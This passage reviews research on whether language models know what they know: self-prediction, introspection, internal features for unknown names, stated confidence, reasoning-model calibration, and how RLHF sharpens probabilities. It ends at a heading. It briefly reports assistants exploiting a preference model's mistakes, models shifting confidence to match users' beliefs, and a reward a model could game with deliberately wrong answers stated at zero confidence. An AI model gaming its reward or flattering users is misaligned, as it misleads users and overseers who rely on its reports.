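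Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

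A second experiment used a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour. Further training on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed that behaviour. The model's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had received no training in predicting the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property in question. Long outputs can't be simulated in one step, which would explain why the models failed to predict properties such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They think something similar could produce P(IK), with the model turning the probabilities of its possible answers into a confidence. If so, P(IK) would miss errors the model makes consistently, as entropy does.

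Llama did not have this advantage on a task more closely related to reliability. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", and Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training a model to predict its own behaviour also did not consistently improve its results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether a self-prediction advantage is evidence of introspection. Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that each may predict itself better merely because it resembles itself more than the other model does. A stricter test would compare nearly identical models. The researchers tested 21 open models without extra training, including some that differed only in their random starting values. Each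 model judged which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words continued a text better, and the researchers compared these judgements with the probabilities the model gave the same text.

A model's judgements matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than this similarity would predict. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that the conclusion that models don't introspect rests on a null result. That conclusion also concerns models without special training, and the models in *Looking Inward* did poorly before training too, so the studies don't contradict each other. Under this stricter standard, the 2022 experiment looks well designed despite its modest numbers. Models A and B had the same architecture and shared some pretraining data, so the small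 gap between them is harder to dismiss than a large one between Llama and GPT-4o.

Newer evidence also supports self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their own decisions and then gave the explanations to other models, which used them to predict what the first model would do. A model's own explanations improved these predictions more than explanations from models in other families did. This held for every family, including Gemma 3, whose models do not write out reasoning before they answer.

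Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a genuine advantage would not be enough to show introspection. They distinguish privileged access, which is using internal states that the input alone doesn't reveal, from second-order computation, which is representing those states as one's own. A model that simulates its answer has privileged access, but it may only be doing the original task again. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the self-prediction results similarly, concluding that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but not that they are explicitly aware of their own processing.

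Singh and colleagues also found a version of the difficulty problem in other introspection tests. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to classify new ones. Llama 3.1 8B could do this, but simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, the model's first representation of the words, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group.

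They had a similar objection to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had altered their activations. In their own version of the experiment, four open models often reported tampering when only the prompt was unusual.

P(IK) can guide a user if it rises and falls with the model's chance of success, even if it involves no second-order computation and the model doesn't represent it as a fact about itself. Singh and colleagues argue that settling the separate question of whether the score counts as "self-knowledge" would take evidence about the model's internal workings as well as its behavior.

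### Internal signals for known and unknown names

Some of that evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into a small number of active features, to look for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones.

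One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the second to "Michael Joordan". The clearest features were in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

The features also affect what the model does. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made it decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions, and could even make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

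The researchers had found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have made use of an existing signal. This goes further than the P(IK) experiments, which showed that such a signal can be extracted but not that the model uses it.

However, a model can be familiar with a name without knowing the answer. A misspelled or invented name is unfamiliar to every model, so the "unknown" feature could reflect how rare a name is in general. Because these experiments test each model separately, they can't rule this out, whereas comparing models on disputed questions could. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signal may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

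The same study also looked for features that predict wrong answers when a chat model doesn't refuse. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary text, the same feature was active in passages about undisclosed or unestablished facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It may therefore represent the general idea of something being unknown more than the model's own ignorance.

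A model can also fail to act on a perfect internal signal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), one direction in a model's activations separated invented names from real ones without error. Yet when asked for the capital of Norlandia, which doesn't exist, the model had about a 99% probability of repeating the name next. The rest of the activation was typically about twelve times as large as the detection signal, and the signal pushed the output away from a refusal and towards a made-up answer.

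Asking a model directly whether it recognizes a name revealed little of this information. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it knew nothing about. Strengthening the "unknown" feature on familiar names moved it towards "No", but the features only slightly influenced what the model said about its own knowledge.

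## Confidence stated in words

A signal inside a model doesn't help someone who reads only its replies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users see the text a model writes but not its token probabilities, and that automated systems acting on the text often don't see them either. Some models have no usable probabilities, for example when they fetch part of an answer from an outside source. Any model that produces text can state its confidence in the reply, and users can ask for it in ordinary language.

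In 2020, Mielke and colleagues built a chatbot that expressed confidence in words, but a separate predictor supplied that confidence. The same year, the writer Gwern Branwen used instructions and examples in the prompt to get GPT-3 to state its uncertainty about simple trivia questions. Lin and colleagues went further by training GPT-3 to estimate its own confidence, then testing it on kinds of question it had not been trained on.

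### Three kinds of probability

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of getting a probability from GPT-3. Asked "What is 952 − 55?", GPT-3 answers 897, and there are three places to look for its confidence in that answer:

- **Answer logit:** the probability GPT-3 gave to the answer "897" itself, normalized. It needs no training.
- **Indirect logit:** the probability of the word "True" when a true/false line follows the answer. This is the same idea as P(True), except that Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 for it, using the actual correctness of each answer.
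- **Verbalized confidence:** what GPT-3 writes after the word "Confidence", such as "61%" or "medium".

The answer logit is a poor measure of confidence when a question has many right answers. There are 46 prime numbers below 208, so a model asked to name one might give each a probability of about 2%, although all are correct. The other two methods estimate the probability that the given answer is right, so the number of other right answers doesn't matter.

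### Training on GPT-3's own success rate

For training, the researchers used the seven of CalibratedMath's 21 tasks that involve addition, subtraction or similar operations such as rounding. These tasks divide into just over 100 sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. For each sub-task, the researchers generated 100 questions, had GPT-3 answer them, and used the share it got right as the confidence label for all 100. If GPT-3 got 61 right, all the answers had the label "61%", including the 39 wrong ones. This gave about 10,000 training examples. In a second version, the label was one of five words, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. For scoring, the researchers converted each word to the midpoint of its range.

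These labels give GPT-3's accuracy on a type of question, not the chance that an individual answer is right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could be labeled with low confidence because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. Training on the labels can also penalize a model for being better calibrated on individual answers. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both are labeled 50%. A model that said 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score but a high training loss. The researchers therefore tracked the Brier score on the training questions and stopped after about 2,700 examples, when it was no longer improving. They considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled, but supervised training was easier through OpenAI's interface.

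The trained model was also tested on two other groups of tasks. "Multi-answer" questions have many right answers, and "multiply-divide" questions have one. GPT-3 found the multi-answer questions much easier than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%, so to be calibrated, the model had to state higher confidences than most of those it had seen in training. The constant baseline in the table always gives the same probability, whichever worked best on the training questions. Scores are percentages, so a model that always stated 50% confidence would have a Brier score of 25.

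| Method | Brier, multi-answer | Brier, multiply-divide | ECE, multi-answer | ECE, multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Verbalized, words | 29.0 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |

Stated numbers clearly did best on the multi-answer questions, where they were the only method with a Brier score below 25, although GPT-3 was still underconfident. On the multiply-divide questions, they did no better than the constant baseline by Brier score and had by far the worst calibration error. The researchers write that verbalized probability "generalizes well to both eval sets", which overstates the multiply-divide result.

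The constant baseline's ECE is the gap between the constant and GPT-3's accuracy. Together with the baseline's Brier score, this implies a constant of about 26% and accuracies of about 58% on multi-answer and 18% on multiply-divide. A stricter baseline that always stated those accuracies would have Brier scores of about 24.4 and 14.6. GPT-3's stated confidence scored slightly better than this on multi-answer and worse on multiply-divide.

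The paper gives two sets of figures for verbalized confidence, one for the version with numbers and one for the version with words. Its main comparison uses the version with numbers. A later table, which compares GPT-3 with simpler predictors, lists 29.0 and 24.0 for multi-answer questions and 12.7 and 10.6 for multiply-divide under "verbalized probability". According to the appendix, these are the scores of the version with words. Both sets are in the revision that Lin and colleagues posted in June 2022. They describe the two versions as performing similarly, but the version with words was much worse on multi-answer questions and better on multiply-divide.

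The researchers also swapped the groups, training on multiply-divide and testing on the other two. On the multi-answer questions, Brier scores then ranged from 30.5 for stated words, the best method, to 43.9 for the indirect logit, the worst. GPT-3 gets few multiplications and divisions right, so labels above 50% were rare in training. The researchers suspect that the trained model writes a number only if it saw that exact number in training, which would make it hard for the model to adjust to easier questions.

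### What GPT-3 learned

GPT-3 may have learned to write out its answer logit, but that can't fully explain the results, because stated confidence did better than the answer logit on multi-answer questions. On multiply-divide, the researchers also found only a moderate correlation between the two methods' scores across sub-tasks.

Another explanation is that GPT-3 learned a rule of thumb, such as lower confidence for longer numbers. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its Brier score was slightly worse than that of the stated words on multi-answer questions (29.7 compared with 29.0) and clearly worse on multiply-divide (17.7 compared with 12.7). Compared with stated numbers, the regression did much worse on multi-answer questions but had a slightly lower calibration error on multiply-divide (18.5 compared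 with 19.0).

Beating three hand-picked features doesn't establish that GPT-3 has self-knowledge. The labels are success rates for types of question, so a model can do well by judging which types are hard, and GPT-3 may have judged this better than a formula with three inputs. The experiment can't distinguish this ability from self-knowledge because Lin and colleagues didn't train a second model on GPT-3's results, as the Anthropic group did with its models A and B.

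The researchers have tentative evidence that GPT-3 had the relevant information before it was trained to state its confidence. They took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) for each question and answer from a GPT-3 model trained to compare texts. A linear probe on these embeddings had a Brier score of 14.0 on multiply-divide, better than the rule of thumb but worse than the confidence stated in words. On the multi-answer questions, its score of 31.2 was worse than both. The embeddings came from a different version of GPT-3 from the one that stated its confidence, but the researchers expected the result to carry over.

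With 50 labelled examples from the training set in its prompt, chosen anew for each question, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. With only a few examples it was visibly miscalibrated, and the improvement began at around 25. The researchers argue that 50 examples cover too few of the tasks and difficulty levels for GPT-3 to have learned new features from them, so the examples must have helped it find features it already had. That seems likely, though 50 examples might be enough to teach it to give low confidence when the numbers are long. The few-shot figures are also averages of GPT-3's five most probable replies, weighted by their probabilities, so they don't purely measure stated confidence.

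The choice of words hardly mattered. "Lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest" worked very slightly worse than "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", so the researchers used the names for all their results with words. GPT-3 had learned a code with five symbols, which doesn't show whether its ordinary use of "high confidence" fits its accuracy or what readers take the phrase to mean. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* criticizes Lin and colleagues for giving each phrase one fixed probability, because people use "high confidence" for a range, such as 80% to 100%.

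### Asking without training

Today's assistants will state their confidence if asked. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023), as cited in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), found that the confidence stated by RLHF models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Stated confidence is therefore a useful substitute, but it changes with the phrasing of the prompt, and the token probabilities it was compared with are a poor baseline.

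The confidence that models state is usually too high. In a study with preregistered main analyses, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because accuracy then changes more than confidence as questions get harder or easier.

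The researchers built a test called LifeEval to study difficulty by itself. A model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the test doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of which questions are hard. With a margin of one year, models stated an average probability of 34.2% when the true probability was 9.6%. Claude Haiku 3 gave nearly the same confidence whatever the difficulty, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty.

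### Do reasoning models state confidence better?

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As in the Constitutional AI experiments, once the reasoning has reached an answer, token probabilities are a poor guide to whether that answer is correct, and Damani and colleagues found them far too high. Stated confidence therefore matters more for these models than it did for GPT-3.

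In LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and the six chat models 0.150. Their guesses were about equally good (54.2% and 52.8%), so knowing more about lifespans doesn't explain the difference. The reasoning models matched their confidence to the difficulty of the question much more closely.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every calibration measure. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for a reasoning model built from the same base. Greater accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On another set of factual questions, a reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57% compared with 64%) but had a lower ECE.

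Yoon and colleagues then edited the reasoning to find out which parts helped. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing the passages in which it tried alternatives and backtracked raised it to 0.161, about as bad as no reasoning (0.150). Considering alternative answers evidently improved calibration more than thinking about confidence did. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of such reasoning; GLM-4's ECE dropped from 0.150 to 0.029.

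*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found them typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The overconfidence grew as the models reasoned for longer, especially on questions they got wrong. The models were also poorly calibrated overall on tasks that needed expert knowledge. This second finding matters because high confidence in wrong answers isn't enough to show miscalibration, since even a calibrated model will be wrong on about ten of every hundred answers to which it assigns 90% confidence.

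Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while Mei and colleagues compared reasoning models with themselves at different levels of effort. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still become less well calibrated when it reasons for too long. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing a model to continue, by adding "Wait" to the end of its reasoning, didn't reliably improve calibration. Even their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

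Other evidence on longer reasoning is less direct. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, had models judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, which is different from judging their own answers. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, and their accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 89.3% when they could search for evidence. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning can make small models worse at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. When Mei and colleagues had models search a finished chain of reasoning for flaws before stating a confidence, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

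Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) isolated the part of stated confidence that is specific to it. In ordinary models, this part generally predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain, but predicted correctness no better than chance. The study found a similar pattern in reasoning models. However, stated confidence as a whole distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven tests of reasoning models.

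### Training with a scoring rule

In the years since, several groups have tried the reinforcement learning that Lin and colleagues passed over. Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

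E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The first part of the reward is needed because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic one would bring the problem back, because an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

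The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, after removing some of the passages needed to answer the questions. The table compares it with the untrained model and with one trained only to answer correctly. The last three columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
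| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Calibration improved greatly with almost no loss of accuracy, and most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA even when prompted to reason about its uncertainty. On other kinds of question, the model trained with the Brier score had an average ECE of 0.21, which is still high. Its Brier score there was also 0.21, not much better than it would get by always saying 50%. It also still gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

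*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Its loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence token closest to the true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence before and after its reasoning, and trains the first figure to match the chance of solving the question and the second to match the correctness of the particular answer. These figures correspond to P(IK) and P(True), but are stated in the model's own words.

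Rewards of this kind work poorly when a model always states the same few numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that their stated confidence was just as high when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that hardly ever says 30% gets few chances to learn when 30% would be right. When Qwen3-8B was trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its ECE went down but its AUROC did not go up. The model had shifted its usual numbers towards its average accuracy without learning which answers were wrong.

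To fix this, they first give the model a round of supervised training, with better labels than those of 2022. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's label halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of that answer. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get the label 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. A question like 10 × 10 would get high confidence regardless of how well the model does on other multiplications. They also balance the labels so that low confidences appear in training as often as high ones.

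This improved all five reinforcement learning methods tested. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics, which it had trained on, and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. The supervised round alone had lowered the ECE on those other questions but made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding reinforcement learning raised the AUROC to 0.713.

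## Why RLHF made models overconfident, and what a temperature adjustment repairs

The reward in RLHF doesn't depend on calibration. The preference model scores the text of a reply, and the score is the same whether the assistant gave that reply a probability of 30% or 99%. Reinforcement learning can improve calibration when the reward depends on it, as in training with a Brier score.

Kadavath and colleagues ran what they call "a quick experiment" on assistants they had trained from their own base models to be helpful and harmless, using the method of Bai and colleagues. They plotted the assistants' calibration on three evaluations, and it looked very poor. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to the assistants' probabilities on all three evaluations largely fixed the problem.

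Kadavath et al. published the calibration curves without error figures, so we don't know how much error remained or whether a temperature of 2 or 3 would have done nearly as well. The poor calibration did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They also warned that heavier training might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair. They concluded only that the result gave some hope that good calibration can survive some forms of further training.

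### What a temperature of 2.5 does

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p′(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the model's raw scores by T, so the adjustment requires only the probabilities. At T = 2.5 the exponent is 0.4. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, raising them to that exponent gives 0.996 and 0.158, and the first option ends up with 0.996/1.154, or about 0.86. The table shows the top option's adjusted probability at other levels of confidence. In the last column, three other options share the remaining probability equally.

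| Top option before | After, two options | After, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

These are large corrections. If T = 2.5 perfectly calibrated an assistant on two-option questions, about 14% of the answers it had rated 99% likely were wrong, instead of 1%.

The usual way to choose T is to collect questions with known answers and find the value that minimizes the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that exactly one value does this if the model gets at least one question wrong. If it gets them all right, the best temperature is zero, which makes the model completely certain. Choosing T on a small set of easy questions can therefore make an overconfident model even more overconfident.

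The statistician D. R. Cox used the same one-number adjustment in 1958 to test yes-or-no forecasts. He fitted the power and took a value below 1 as a sign that the forecasts varied too much. A power of 0.4 would suggest the same here.

### Why training for reward sharpens a model

Pretraining favors calibration because it minimizes the cross-entropy loss on the text that actually came next. If a model gives 70% to a class of answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and long pretraining will probably make such a simple improvement. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining reaches this point, and give reasons to find the assumption plausible.

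A reward for right answers works differently. As an invented example, take a group of questions that all look alike to the model, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the model picks A with probability q, the two kinds of training have these targets:

- Expected reward: 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1.
- Expected cross-entropy loss: −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6.

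Given the same evidence, a pretrained model says A 60% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it says A every time.

It is less obvious why a single temperature should be able to reverse this. The following derivation is an illustration and doesn't come from the Anthropic study. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over replies, π the trained model's, r the reward and λ the weight of the penalty, training aims to maximize

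E[r] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The best solution is

π ∝ π₀ · exp(r/λ)

Now suppose that people tend to prefer the replies that the starting model already found likely, so that r = c·log π₀ plus a constant. Then exp(r/λ) is proportional to π₀ to the power c/λ, and

π ∝ π₀^(1 + c/λ)

The trained model is then the starting model at a lower temperature, and applying T = 1 + c/λ recovers the original probabilities exactly. T is 2.5 when c is 1.5 times λ. In that case, if the starting model gives two options 70% and 30%, the trained model gives them 89% and 11%, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original 70% and 30%.

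The formula describes the result of training to completion, which Bai and colleagues didn't do. Their λ was 0.001, so small that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With that λ, training to completion would multiply the odds of one reply over another by about 22,000 if its reward were only 0.01 higher. But the same form of distribution can arise without a penalty. If each training step multiplies the probability of every reply by exp(εr), where ε is a small step size, and then rescales, the distribution after n steps is proportional to π₀ · exp(nεr). The amount of training, nε, takes the place of 1/λ, so more training means a lower effective temperature.

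Real training is more complicated than this, but Bai and colleagues observed that RLHF progressively reduced the entropy of their models' outputs, which they call a falling "effective temperature". They also found that early in training the reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. They speculate that this relation may mark the stage when RLHF focuses a model on some of its existing behaviour, before teaching it anything new. If so, a temperature adjustment is most likely to work after light training, which fits the warning in the July study.

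### The same pattern in gender bias

Kadavath and colleagues point to a parallel in a test of gender bias by Bai and colleagues. The test asked models to complete sentences such as "For work, the gal is a", with 76 occupations and 12 pairs of gendered words. The bias for an occupation was the average of

log [ P(occupation | female word) / P(occupation | male word) ]

and the overall score was the average size of this number, whatever its sign. RLHF models had higher scores than the models they started from. Their scores closely resembled those of the starting models at a temperature of about 0.6.

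A lower temperature would produce this result. If a model gives "nurse" a probability of 2% after "gal" and 1% after "guy", the ratio is 2. At T = 0.6, the probabilities are raised to the power 1.67, and the ratio becomes about 3.2 if both are then rescaled by the same amount. All the biases should grow by about the same factor and keep their direction. Bai and colleagues found that the biases of the two kinds of model were very strongly correlated across the 76 occupations. The scores also rose with model size, which they attributed to training the larger models for longer.

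The change went in the same direction in both experiments but differed in size. Undoing a temperature of 0.6 would take T ≈ 1.7, well below 2.5. The gap may come partly from differences between the models and partly from the targets, since one experiment used the starting model for comparison and the other used perfect calibration. Training may also lower the effective temperature by different amounts on different kinds of text.

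In an earlier version of the bias test, RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". This change does not resemble the effect of a lower temperature. The researchers had to rewrite the test because these models so rarely gave the answers it measured.

### Calibrated preferences and uncalibrated replies

The preference models in RLHF can be well calibrated even when the assistants trained on them are not. If the preference model scores reply A higher than reply B by Δ, it implies that a person will prefer A with probability

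P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A score difference of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% predicted chance that a crowdworker prefers the higher-scored one, and a difference of 3 corresponds to 95%. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against crowdworkers' choices on held-out comparisons. Preference models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

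That calibration describes people's choices between two replies, not how often the assistant should produce each one. If 73% of people prefer A, an assistant trained to maximize the score will learn to give A every time. The penalty could in principle prevent this. With λ = 1 and a starting model that assigns A and B equal probability, the formula for π gives A odds of e^Δ to 1, so the assistant would produce A 73% of the time, as often as people prefer it. With the researchers' λ of 0.001, the odds at the end of training would be e^1000 to 1.

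Preferences also don't measure truth. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The preference models picked up some of these habits, and in a few cases rated a misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. An assistant whose probabilities matched people's preferences perfectly could still be badly calibrated about which of its answers are correct.

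The preference models were also less reliable at high scores, which is where training pushes the assistant. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained an assistant on the scores of one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first but began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples. The model used in training gave higher scores, as if the assistant had learned to exploit its particular mistakes. When crowdworkers compared versions of the final assistants, the improvement was smaller than the scores predicted, largely because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the training prompts.

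Better replies are also harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final preference model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between replies from the early models, 70% between replies that a preference model had already picked as the best of several samples, and 67% between replies from RLHF models. They thought the main problem was a lack of data at high scores, so they collected new comparisons from their latest assistants and retrained roughly every week.

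### What one temperature leaves unrepaired

Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first, because raising probabilities to the same positive power keeps them in the same order. Accuracy therefore stays the same, which is fine if only the confidence is wrong, but temperature scaling can't recover a right answer that RLHF has pushed into second place.

The KL illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward has a second part, s, that has nothing to do with what the starting model found likely. After the temperature T = 1 + c/λ has removed the sharpening, the distribution is still

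π₀ · exp(s / (λ + c))

up to rescaling. Take the starting model that gave A 70% and B 30%, with c = 1.5λ as before, and let B earn an extra reward of 3λ. The trained model now gives B 71%. A temperature of 2.5 reduces this to 59%, but the model still prefers B, and no temperature can bring A back.

Agreement with the user is a likely source of such a reward. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs. The extra reward then varies with the user's opinion from one conversation to the next, and a fixed temperature can't account for that.

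A temperature also can't make different corrections to questions on which the model is equally confident. Suppose a model gives 90% to its answer on every two-option question in history and law, and is right on 90% of the history questions but only 60% of the law questions. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 75%. A temperature of 2 turns every 90% into 75%, and the ECE on the whole set drops from 0.15 to zero. But the model is now underconfident by 15 points on history, where it was perfectly calibrated before, and still overconfident by 15 points on law. The 2022 experiment was a better test than a single ECE over pooled questions, since the researchers applied the same temperature to three evaluations and looked at each separately. The same cancellation could still have happened among the subjects within each evaluation.

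With more than two options, a temperature can even change which questions the model seems most sure about. Take two questions with five options each:

| Probabilities before | Top option before | Top option at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49, 0, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.52, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Before the adjustment, the model is slightly more confident about the second question. Afterwards it is much more confident about the first, because the four weak options on the second question all gain probability while the impossible options on the first gain none. Since the adjustment can reorder questions by confidence, it can raise or lower the AUROC. With only two options per question, the order never changes, so the AUROC stays the same.

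A more flexible correction could avoid some of these limits, for example by giving each option its own temperature and adding a constant to its score. But Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among corrections that are linear in the model's scores, only a single temperature is guaranteed to keep the model's chosen answer. A more flexible method must therefore either change some answers or be nonlinear, for instance by using a second network to choose a temperature for each question. Mattei and Loureiro add that the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases, and that it is still an open question why a single temperature works as well as it does.

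In longer answers, software applies a temperature to one token at a time, which differs from applying it to the probability of the whole answer. Mattei and Loureiro give a toy model that writes two tokens. At a temperature of 1, its first token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second token is nearly certain after a 0 and close to a coin toss after a 1. Lowering the temperature favours 1 as the first token, which makes the second token harder to predict. As the temperature falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the entropy of the whole text rises slightly, although a lower temperature should make text more predictable. A temperature that repairs the probabilities of option letters may therefore not repair those of written answers.

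### What later models show

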